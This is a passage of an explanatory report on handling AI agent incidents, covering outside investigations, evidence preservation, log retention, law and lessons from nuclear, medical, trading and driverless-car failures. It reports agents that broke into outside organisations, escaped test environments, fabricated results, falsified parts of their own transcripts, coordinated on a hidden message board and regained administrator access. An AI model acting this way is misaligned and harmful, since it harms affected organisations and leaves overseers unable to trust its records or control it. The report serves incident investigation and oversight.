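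The second part of the objection is that staff may leave out their own mistakes if they expect punishment. Many software companies, including Google, therefore review incidents without blame. The reviewers assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew, and ask what made the mistake easy to make. In the invented case, they would ask why a search for one job number didn't return copies of that job, rather than dwell on Okafor's failure to think of them.

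Ezell and colleagues borrow a similar approach from aviation, where investigators classify causes at four levels: the organisation's processes, supervision, working conditions and the unsafe act itself. An individual's error is only the last of these. Investigators who use this method tend to find repairs that remain effective after the person who made the mistake has left.

Critics can reply that a review without blame lets powerful people escape responsibility. A senior manager who overrules two warnings to meet a release date has not made the same kind of mistake as an engineer who runs a bad search. The record should therefore name who made each decision, even if the version shared for learning gives only job titles. Protection from discipline should cover honest errors that people report, but not false entries, deleted evidence or a knowing breach of a restart condition. Staff need to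 know these limits before an incident, because a promise of protection made afterwards will look like a favour to whoever receives it.

A company can still keep a frank record private. The public AI Incident Database relies mainly on press reports, which rarely contain enough technical detail for another developer to avoid the same failure. Its editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one. The paper also cites a 2022 study that drew on public reports from official investigators to identify 24 sources of risk in the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Few AI incidents have such reports.

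### METR's proposal for outside investigations

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI first admitted its part in the break-in, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. It lists the questions an external investigation should answer and the access investigators might need. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers either leading those investigations or reviewing them closely.

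METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, which is evidence that such incidents are common enough to log. Some agents had broken out of test environments or fabricated results, and some had tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave non-public information for the report. The count doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because it depends on what the companies noticed and shared.

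One set of METR's questions for investigators concerns the agents' behaviour: which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. With a good incident record, investigators could answer the first two almost immediately. Answering the last would require experiments, because a record shows only what the agents did.

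The other questions concern the root cause. Investigators would look for training runs that rewarded the behaviour and ask whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause. METR wants them to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also train a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests doing narrower ones first to establish the basic facts.

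For an agent still in training, these plans mean that "exact version" should include the training runs behind it, and the developer has to keep that version in working order. A company that deletes a misbehaving checkpoint as a precaution may destroy the best means of finding out why it misbehaved. The restart entry should also state whether the fix removes a cause or only blocks one result of it. OpenAI's repairs of early July would clearly have counted as the second kind.

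The first outside investigation at OpenAI was much smaller than METR's plan. Greenblatt and two METR researchers spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI and focused on one week of activity. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the researchers but objected to the terms. The commenter wanted OpenAI to give investigators full editorial independence and the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. If OpenAI would not, the commenter proposed laws to require this for incidents above a set severity.

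The criticism of the scope is fair, since the week the researchers mainly studied leaves out the decisions made in June. Still, within about six weeks of the break-in, they had produced an independent description of what the agents did, using six days of work. METR had recommended this kind of early, narrow investigation.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents as well, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's first evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly and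 with which it already runs a joint business. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

All of this remains voluntary, and the companies largely decide what outsiders may see. Tom's Guide points out that investigators need to be able to explain what they could not check. A developer could make that easier by including each investigator's request and the answer in the incident record, along with who refused and why if the request was denied.

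## Preserving evidence before a repair or restart

Outside investigators can examine only what a company still has, which depends on what its engineers did in the first hours after a halt. To get back to work, engineers want to delete whatever the agent left behind and rebuild or restart the damaged machines. Each of these steps can destroy evidence of the cause. Deleting an agent's files may remove the clearest sign of what it was doing. Reimaging a machine, which means wiping its disk and installing clean software, erases the traces of how the agent took control of it. Restarting a machine clears its memory and may overwrite its logs.

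The engineers have good reasons to hurry, because a compromised service can do more damage while it stays connected. OpenAI reports that on 19 July 2026, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the company's package service, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI did not yet know about this material, so it had not kept it there as evidence, but the case shows why leaving evidence in place is risky. Responders need to copy it to a place the agents can't reach and then remove the original.

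### What to secure first

Digital investigators usually start with whatever will disappear soonest. With a halted AI system, responders should switch off automatic deletion wherever there may be evidence before copying anything. This often takes only minutes and gives them time for the slower work.

| Evidence, in order of copying | What destroys it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Running state (memory, active programs, open connections) | Ending the program or restarting the machine | Disconnect the machine, then save its memory and disk |
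| Agent transcripts and tool logs | Clean-up when a job ends, short retention | Copy them for the halted run and for runs that shared its tools |
| Model weights and settings | More training, deletion as a precaution, edits during the repair | Move the exact version to restricted storage |
| Access logs | Scheduled deletion, removal of accounts | Export them before deleting any account |
| Copies held by outside parties | The owner's own clean-up | Ask the owner on the first day to keep them |

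The running state may include unsaved text that the agent was working with. Engineers can often pause a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and save its memory and disk together. What they can save depends on how they stopped the agent. After a stop through OpenAI's Control Room, for example, the job's own program may still be running, in which case engineers can copy its memory. Any script that the agent started may also be running, so engineers should disconnect the machine from the network first.

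Copying a machine's memory before a repair or restart isn't always worth the delay. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of programs that models had created, and the company also reimaged the machines it knew the agents had compromised. OpenAI's account doesn't mention copying memory before these steps. Agents had held administrator access only hours earlier, so acting quickly was reasonable. Putting speed first would be harder to defend if the machine had already been disconnected for a day.

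A transcript contains what an agent read and wrote, often including its reasoning, while a tool log comes from the software that carried out its commands. Responders need both, because the two may differ. They also need the transcripts of neighbouring runs. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July, and no single transcript could have shown what they were doing together.

Model weights take up a lot of space, but they remain in storage until someone deletes a misbehaving model to be safe, or trains it further and saves the result over the old version. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. This preserved the model but made it harder to run. Settings are easier to lose because the agent's instructions, tool permissions and software versions may all be in files that engineers edit during the repair.

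Access logs record which account did what, but they are hard to interpret once the accounts are gone. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Before removing accounts, responders should export each one's creation time, permissions and activity. Disabling something usually preserves more evidence than deleting it, and OpenAI's responders disabled the 311 sections of the package service that agents had used for messages.

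Outside copies come last in the table because the developer can't copy most of them. It should still ask the owners early to keep them, since it can't control when they are deleted. In July the agents had stored files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI preserved the publicly accessible files as part of removing them, and they included the Hugging Face credentials that led it to connect its agents to the attack. If OpenAI had deleted the files at once, it could have lost that clue. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the account and the address of OpenAI's package service.

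Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also worked from code that a customer of a third company, Modal, was running on its platform. The best record of that part of the attack may therefore have belonged to that customer, who had no dealings with OpenAI over the evaluation.

If an agent is still doing harm, responders must contain it before they preserve evidence, and they should write down what they changed. A halted system usually does no harm while it waits, so the person who approves the restart can insist that the evidence be copied first.

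### The rebuild of 5 and 6 July

OpenAI's two accounts of how it handled the package service on 5 and 6 July seem to conflict. The technical report says the company took the compromised service offline and "preserved its storage". The article OpenAI published the same day says the rebuild "had the side effect of clearing the message board".

Both can be true because they describe different copies. OpenAI kept the old service's stored data, which would include any messages the agents had left there, and directed traffic to a newly built service that started without those messages.

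This was good practice for preserving evidence. Repairing the old service in place would have changed the files that showed what had happened to it. By replacing it, the engineers restored the service quickly and kept the old storage. They may have lost the contents of the old service's memory, which "storage" would not normally include, but the service had already failed the night before.

Much of the early history survived. In August, OpenAI reported that an agent first wrote a file to the old service on 20 April, quoted a note an agent left on 12 May, and gave the minute at which agents created each of two administrator accounts on 26 June. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this came from the preserved storage and how much from transcripts or other logs.

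The clearing probably mattered more, though, for the people deciding whether to resume the evaluations. The live service no longer held any messages, so an engineer who inspected it on 6 July would have found a clean system and could easily have taken that as proof that the problem was over. To learn about the message board, someone had to open the old storage and look for conversations between agents as well as signs of a break-in. The leaders of the response had no reason to ask for this because they had not heard of the board. Neither account of the rebuild gives the date when anyone first read the saved messages.

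Preserving the evidence therefore did little to inform the restart decision. A company can have someone read a sample of the preserved material before a restart is approved, and have the approver ask what it contained. There was too little time to read everything before the evaluations resumed, but agents had been using the board to ask one another for files and to share ways of reaching the internet, so a responder who read even a few dozen messages would have had a good chance of noticing that they were cooperating. That would have given the responder a reason to check whether the agents started again after the restart.

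### When the system wrote part of its own record

Investigators of an AI agent have to consider whether it edited its own logs, because it may have been able to write to the machine that kept them. Greenblatt and his METR colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, although by 13 July the agents had found no way to change earlier entries.

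Developers should keep logs where the AI system can't change them. A separate component has to record each event as it happens and send it to a store that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to edit old ones. For example, the service that runs the model can record the model's output, and the network equipment can record the agent's connections. An agent that controls its own machine may be able to falsify what that machine reports, but it would have to break into other systems to change their records. If the records disagree, the investigator should normally trust the one the agent couldn't reach and try to find out why they differ.

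The separate store also needs its own credentials. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Whatever those credentials allowed, a company should store the credentials for its logs apart from its other secrets.

Investigators often compute a digital fingerprint of a file when they collect it, so they can later show that nobody has altered the copy. This is worth doing, but a matching fingerprint can't reveal a false entry that was already in the file, so investigators still need to check an agent's own account of its actions against an independent log.

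### What METR and Redwood Research could check

According to Greenblatt, OpenAI limited the three researchers' inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI investigated. The researchers therefore could not judge how OpenAI had handled the evidence, even though the rebuild of 5 July fell within the inquiry's dates.

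The site visit was originally planned for two days at the end of July but grew to six. OpenAI invited the researchers back for two days in early August to clear up questions about the data, and for two more in the middle of the month, when it gave them a fuller set of transcripts because the researchers had found the earlier set incomplete. The extra visits improved the findings. Even with complete logs, a reader can misunderstand them if there is nobody to ask. The researchers learned only on the third visit that a term in many of the messages, which they had thought referred to a phase of the agents' project, was an agent's name.

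Three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. A small part of the relevant activity was missing. They couldn't read all this in the time they had, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". Such agents can miss an important passage without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to preserve the original logs rather than summaries, because other investigators can then repeat the search with better tools.

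OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They say they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by its conclusions.

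Investigators who arrive sooner after an incident lose less evidence. The researchers first entered OpenAI's offices on 29 July, 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would begin assessments inside the company. The assessment protocols include a secure on-site environment and a way to resolve disputes. If their terms allow it, assessors already inside the company when an incident happens could ask for evidence before a repair removes it.

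### How long to keep the logs

Several of the events of 2026 came to light only because someone reviewed old logs. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's incident prompted reviews across the industry, and that Anthropic's review found three Claude models had hacked real organisations during evaluations run by outside groups. Anthropic disclosed this at the end of July, and Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations dated back to April, so Anthropic could find these events only because someone had kept usable records for about three months. When contractors run the tests, their contract with the developer also has to cover record retention.

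The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) in its own review, expects the work to take months, and has informed more than 100 organisations. A notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke in, because OpenAI also alerts organisations to possible problems, according to TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*.

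In one event from the review, an agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June and OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days might never have known. Even keeping logs for 90 days would have been slightly too short for the package service, because the record of the first file, from 20 April, would have expired on 19 July, the day before OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

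These cases are a biased sample because a review can find only events that left a record. They are good evidence that keeping records for several months is useful, but they can't show how many events a longer period would have revealed.

Keeping more data adds storage costs, but searching it costs far more. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 50 petabytes would cost $1 million a month, or less in slower archive storage. TechCentral.ie puts OpenAI's spending on the investigation at over $500,000 a day, so two days of searching cost more than a month of storage at that price. OpenAI uses AI to scan the data, but it still blamed the volume for its delay in reporting a June intrusion into a government website in New South Wales.

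A developer can reduce both problems by keeping different records for different periods. Lists of logins, outside connections and tool commands are much smaller than full transcripts, and they are often enough to show that something happened. The developer could keep these lists for a year or more and full transcripts for several months, but delete nothing connected with a halt until the incident lead allows it.

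Privacy is a stronger reason for deleting conversations with users. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* relays a report by 404 Media that OpenAI has contractors read users' chats to rate the answers. The chats are filtered first, but OpenAI admitted that the filter can miss personal data, especially in shorter chats. Although the contractors were not investigating incidents, logs kept for an investigation could also reach readers the user never expected unless the company restricts access.

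Some business customers use OpenAI's Zero Data Retention option. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) reports that under this option OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing a request, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. In August 2026 the company previewed a system that looks for patterns of misuse across a customer's related requests. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a signal identifying the type of activity. That signal could be enough to justify declaring an incident, but not to explain what happened. The customer would hold the evidence, so the incident lead would have to treat the customer as an outside party and immediately ask it to keep its logs.

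The conflict is smaller in training and testing, where the events at OpenAI and Anthropic took place. These runs don't normally serve the public, so a developer can rarely cite users' privacy to justify deleting the logs early. The logs may still contain other people's data. For example, the agents in July copied private material from Hugging Face. The developer should therefore restrict access to such logs and eventually remove the copied data with the owner's agreement.

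### What the law requires

Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to investigate a serious incident without delay after reporting it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't have to wait for their permission. The rule restricts investigations that alter the system, so it is less clear whether it also covers a simple repair made to restore service. It also appears in a paragraph about what happens after a report, when much of the evidence may already be gone. The Act generally excludes research and testing on AI systems before they reach the market, so it would not cover a run like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

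Article 19 of the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use such systems. Logs kept for six months would still have existed when each delayed discovery described above was made.

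Neither logging duty applies yet. The EU's digital omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. Article 73(6) also applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

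American aviation law is much stricter. After any accident or incident that an aircraft's operator has to report, 49 CFR 830.10 requires the operator to preserve, as far as possible, the wreckage, cargo, mail and all records, including the flight and voice recorders. This duty lasts until the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody of them or releases them. Before the Board takes custody, people may move the wreckage only as far as necessary to free the injured or trapped, prevent further damage to it, or protect the public. If possible, they should sketch, photograph and make notes on how it lay before moving it. The operator must also keep its internal documents about the event until the Board says otherwise.

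The exceptions would suit an AI company well. Responders could change a compromised system to stop harm or prevent the loss of evidence, recording its condition first when possible. For other purposes, such as getting an evaluation back on schedule, they would wait for a release. Engineers can copy a disk or a model exactly and then let the original run again, which investigators can't do with wreckage. An AI rule could therefore allow the system's release once somebody has checked the copies, which might take hours, while aircraft wreckage may stay in custody for months. The company would also need someone to take on the Board's role, preferably from outside the team that wants to restart.

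A company may also have a legal duty to preserve evidence, which in US federal courts generally begins when it should reasonably expect a lawsuit. In 2026, 15 US states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. A demand like this makes it hard for a company to claim later that it did not expect a lawsuit. If the company then loses electronic information because it did not take reasonable care, and cannot replace it, a court can impose penalties, although the harshest are for deliberate destruction.

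A lawsuit can require a company to preserve more than an investigation needs. In May 2025, a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had chosen to delete. Most of those users had nothing to do with the case. A company can lower the risk of such an order by showing early that it has already saved the records for the specific runs, accounts and dates relevant to the case. To show this, it needs a written list of what it saved, because the memory of the engineers who made the repair is not enough.

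## How other high-risk fields handle stops, deadlines and records

Aviation has its wreckage rules, and other dangerous or expensive industries have developed their own rules over decades for what should happen after a machine stops. Some of those rules followed failures much like OpenAI's, in which staff restarted a machine without knowing why it had stopped, overlooked a warning, or sent a regulator a report on time but left out the worst fact. Nuclear power comes closest to what supporters of a declaration deadline want for AI, because American plants have a declaration deadline measured in minutes.

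### Fifteen minutes in a nuclear plant

Under Appendix E to Part 50 of the US nuclear regulations, a power plant must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after its operators have indications that the plant has exceeded an emergency action level. The Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level* defines these levels as the specific events or symptoms that signal an emergency to the staff. Plants set them long in advance. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, publishes a generic set, including thresholds for the barriers that keep radioactive material in, and says the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has endorsed the method. An operator compares a reading with a threshold and doesn't have to explain the reading first.

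The 15 minutes start when the indications are available, even if nobody has looked at them. Appendix E also forbids operators from treating the time as a grace period to repair the plant and avoid a declaration. They may still act at once to protect the public, as long as any delay in declaring doesn't prevent state and local authorities from doing the same.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows the danger of waiting for a diagnosis before declaring an emergency. Soon after 4:00 a.m., a relief valve stuck open and cooling water began to escape. The operators misread the situation and did not stop the leak until 6:22. Plant staff declared a site emergency at about 6:56, as radiation readings rose, and a general emergency at 7:24. Thresholds based on readings would probably have required a declaration much earlier, while the operators were still wrong about the cause.

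The NRC says the limit is short because immediate action may be needed outside the plant. After declaring an emergency, the plant must tell the state and county within 15 minutes, and the NRC as soon as possible and within an hour. The lowest of the four emergency classes is for events that pose no threat to public safety, so a shift manager can declare an emergency without predicting a disaster. The same decision is much harder for staff at an AI company that has only one grade of incident and requires a full response to it.

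An event can also end before anyone declares it, as often happens when an engineer halts an AI system. Under NUREG-1022, the NRC's reporting guidance, a plant that discovers it met the conditions for an emergency but no longer does doesn't need to declare the emergency retrospectively. It must still notify the NRC within an hour of the discovery. A similar rule would stop an AI team from arguing that a successful halt left nothing to record.

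### Reporting the shutdown itself

A nuclear plant has to report an unplanned shutdown even when there is no emergency. Under 10 CFR 50.72, the plant must notify the NRC within four hours if the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down, operates while the reactor is critical (sustaining a chain reaction). This is the rule as it stood in July 2026, published in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*.

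The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2* describes a report of this kind from the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. Operators shut down Unit 2 by hand while it was running at 25% of its rated power. The event fell into none of the four emergency classes, but the plant still had to report it, and the reporting period began without anyone having to decide first that the shutdown was serious.

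The rule exempts a shutdown that "results from and is part of a pre-planned sequence" of testing or operation. That wording would suit an AI company because so many of its alarms come from its own tests. Under an equivalent rule, staff could close the record of a halt only if the test plan had included it. The exemption would not have covered what OpenAI's responders found on 27 June 2026.

A plant's first call to the NRC can be incomplete. During the event, the plant must immediately report any worsening, the results of later assessments, how well its protective measures are working, and information about plant behaviour "that is not understood". If the plant later finds that the event was not reportable, it can retract the notification. The NRC publishes the retraction with the original text, so the correction is visible.

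A written report follows within 60 days of discovery. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* lists its contents, which include:

- the plant's condition beforehand and the approximate times of events
- the cause and effect of each failure or human error, if known
- how staff discovered each failure
- the safety systems that operated, and others that could have done the job of those that failed
- planned corrective action and earlier similar events at the plant
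- the name and telephone number of someone who can explain the event.

A nuclear plant's report must make sense to a reader who understands nuclear plants but doesn't know that one. An AI incident record written to the same standard would be useful to an engineer from another team or an outside investigator. The entries on backup systems would also suit AI, because the developer would have to say which other safeguard would have worked if the one that stopped the agent had failed. The list of required entries doesn't include who approved the restart or why, so an AI company would have to add those.

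The NRC is now reconsidering which events justify a prompt call. Its *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) records that the Nuclear Energy Institute asked it in 2018 to drop immediate reports of nonemergency events. NRC staff concluded in November 2022 that the agency could eliminate six of the notifications and should clarify its guidance on two more, according to an NRC presentation. An NRC paper on the resulting proposal gives the reasons for dropping a report: the report isn't important to safety, it needs no prompt action by the NRC, or the NRC can follow the matter another way. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists changes to nonemergency reporting among the proposals that the agency published in September 2026, which are not yet final.

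These proposals concern calls to the regulator about events below the level of an emergency, so they are weak evidence against a prompt internal record, which a plant's own staff would need anyway. They do support separating the duty to record from the duty to report. An AI developer could record every halt within minutes and tell a regulator only about those the regulator might act on.

### Therac-25 and the habit of pressing "proceed"

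The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation, gave massive overdoses to six people in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from court papers, regulators' files and correspondence.

When its software detected a problem, the machine could stop in two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. A "treatment pause" left the settings in place, and the operator could resume by pressing a single key, P for "proceed". After five pauses, the machine required a reset. Many of the messages on the screen consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain.

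Operators saw these messages often, and most did not involve patient safety. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to doses that were too low. An operator at the cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, testified that stops were not unusual and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. Pressing P was a sensible response because, in her experience, the machine often stopped and nobody was harmed.

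In Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July 1985, a radiation therapy machine paused after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P to proceed, and did so again after each pause until the fifth, which suspended the treatment. A hospital technician found nothing wrong with the machine, but the patient had received a large overdose.

In Tyler on 21 March 1986, the machine paused, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated an underdose. The operator pressed P to continue, and the patient, who had already felt a burning shock, received another. The centre took the machine out of service, but engineers could not reproduce the fault. The manufacturer told the centre's physicist that it knew of no other overdoses, despite the case in Hamilton. The machine returned to use on 7 April. Four days later the same message appeared and another patient received a fatal overdose. The physicist and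 the operator then worked out that the fault depended on how fast she edited the treatment data.

For AI, the closest parallel is a monitor that pauses an agent and lets the user continue, like the one OpenAI introduced for long-running tasks. If nearly every pause is harmless, users will learn to continue without reading the message. A limit on repeated approvals would help a little, but the Therac-25 had one and the Hamilton operator reached it. The monitor also has to show the user what it detected, and repeated pauses with the same unexplained cause should go to someone who can keep the agent stopped. The Tyler case shows why failing to reproduce a fault is a poor reason to approve a restart. It is an even worse reason with an AI model, because the model's answers vary.

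The case also supports critics of needless alarms. Operators would have found it hard to stay disciplined through 40 stops a day. The manufacturer needed to remove the harmless stops, or at least make the dangerous ones look different.

US hospitals had no federal duty to report device failures in 1985, but Congress introduced one in 1990. Under 21 CFR Part 803, a hospital must tell both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer within 10 working days of learning that a device may have caused a death. If the device may have caused a serious injury, the hospital must tell the manufacturer within the same period. The manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA, or five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health or the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports.

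Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury, so the FDA treats some near misses like injuries. Part 803 requires companies to keep a file on each event, including their deliberations about whether it was reportable. An AI company could apply the same rule to downgraded records. The reporting periods, however, are too long to guide anyone on the day of a halt. If a manufacturer had reported the first Tyler accident on the thirtieth day, the second would already have happened.

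### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an error in its automated trading system. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described the failure in an October 2013 order that also fined Knight $12 million.

Knight had installed new code for sending customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new system switched it on by accident. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the order router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had the evidence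 for about an hour and a half before the first bad trade.

In the next 45 minutes the router handled 212 customer orders and made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's engineers tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the old function too and increased the losses. Knight had no written procedures for responding to a serious incident.

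Knight was losing roughly $10 million a minute, so even a 15-minute declaration deadline would have been expensive. It needed someone with the authority to stop the system at once and investigate afterwards. A halted AI system has already been stopped, so the first 90 minutes of Knight's failure are more relevant to the case for fast declaration than the last 45. The emails were alerts under any reasonable definition, but no one had the job of reading them, and a deadline could not start running until someone did.

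Knight's emails also show the weakness of a deadline that starts when a person becomes aware of a problem. Under the nuclear rule, the deadline starts when the information is available. An AI company could do the same for its most serious monitors, so that the deadline starts even if nobody reads the alert. Staff might then miss deadlines without being at fault, but the company would learn that nobody had been watching.

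### How financial regulators stage their reports

The SEC adopted Regulation SCI in 2014 after a series of technical failures in the markets. It applies to stock exchanges, clearing houses and certain other trading and data services, though not to ordinary brokers like Knight. An "SCI event" is a disruption, intrusion or compliance failure in one of their important systems. Once a responsible manager has a reasonable basis to conclude that such an event has occurred, the organisation must notify the SEC immediately and follow up in writing within 24 hours, using its best efforts and the information it has. It must then provide updates, and send a final report within five business days after it has both resolved the event and closed its investigation. If that takes more than 30 days from the event, it must send an interim report by the thirtieth day.

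The period starts when the manager reaches a conclusion, so an engineer could hold back a warning without starting it. Regulation SCI addresses this by requiring procedures for quickly passing information to the responsible managers. OpenAI lacked an effective way to do this in June 2026. Events with little or no effect can be reported in a quarterly summary, although compliance failures with that little effect need only a record that the SEC can inspect.

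In May 2024 the SEC fined Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, $10 million for not immediately reporting an intrusion that turned out to be small. An outside party had warned the company in April 2021 of a possible intrusion through a flaw in remote-access software. The company found malicious code on one device and took several days to assess it before concluding that the effect was minimal. The exception would have applied only if staff had reached that conclusion, or a reasonable estimate of it, straight away, so it leaves almost no time to "confirm first".

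The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the firm classifies the incident as major after those 24 hours, it has four hours from the classification to send the notice. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice, even if nothing has changed, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report.

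DORA makes incidents easier to classify by setting numerical thresholds. Gomez and colleagues list several: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration, at least two EU countries affected, or a financial impact above €100,000. An incident doesn't have to meet all of them to be major. A malicious intrusion that may cause data losses can qualify without meeting any two of the others, provided it affects critical services. That exception matters for AI. The agents at OpenAI disrupted few users in June, so counts of affected customers would have made their activity look minor.

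Under DORA, if a deadline falls on a weekend or public holiday, many firms may wait until noon on the next working day, but banks and trading venues may not do so for the first two reports. Given when OpenAI's alerts arrived, an AI company that copied DORA would want the rule for banks.

### Cruise's punctual reports

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi then automatically restarted and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it and making her injuries worse.

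Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. At the time, the agency's order on automated driving required a report within one day and an update after 10 days. Cruise sent both, but neither mentioned the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew of it before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise had planned to rely on the video to show officials the dragging, but connection problems disrupted some showings and staff did not describe the dragging aloud.

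Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. In November it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, in a deal with federal prosecutors that postponed the prosecution and could end it. California had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash, and that suspension cost the company far more than either penalty.

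Cruise knew about the crash immediately and reported it on time, so a declaration deadline would not have helped. The company needed a first report that separated what staff had seen from what they still had to check, and a rule against omitting a known harm because the account was provisional. Cruise should have listed the dragging as a known harm from the first morning. An incident lead could have compared the draft with the internal record before the company sent it.

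NHTSA has since relaxed the time limit. Under the third amendment to the order, in force from 16 June 2025, companies have five days to report the more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or involve a pedestrian. The five days start when a company has notice of a crash, and under the order even an unverified allegation or media report counts as notice. A five-day limit that starts at that point may produce earlier reports than a one-day limit that starts after an internal inquiry.

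### Discovery in Europe, materiality in America

NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires organisations to report significant incidents in three stages. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation must send a progress report instead, then the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

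In the early warning, the organisation has to state little more than whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. The national response team should reply within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, practical advice. The reply gives staff a reason to report while they still know very little. An AI developer could do the same internally by having its incident lead answer every first entry, so that an engineer who opens a record gets help.

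US public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, as CNA explains. The SEC requires companies to make that determination without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, but sets no number of days for it.

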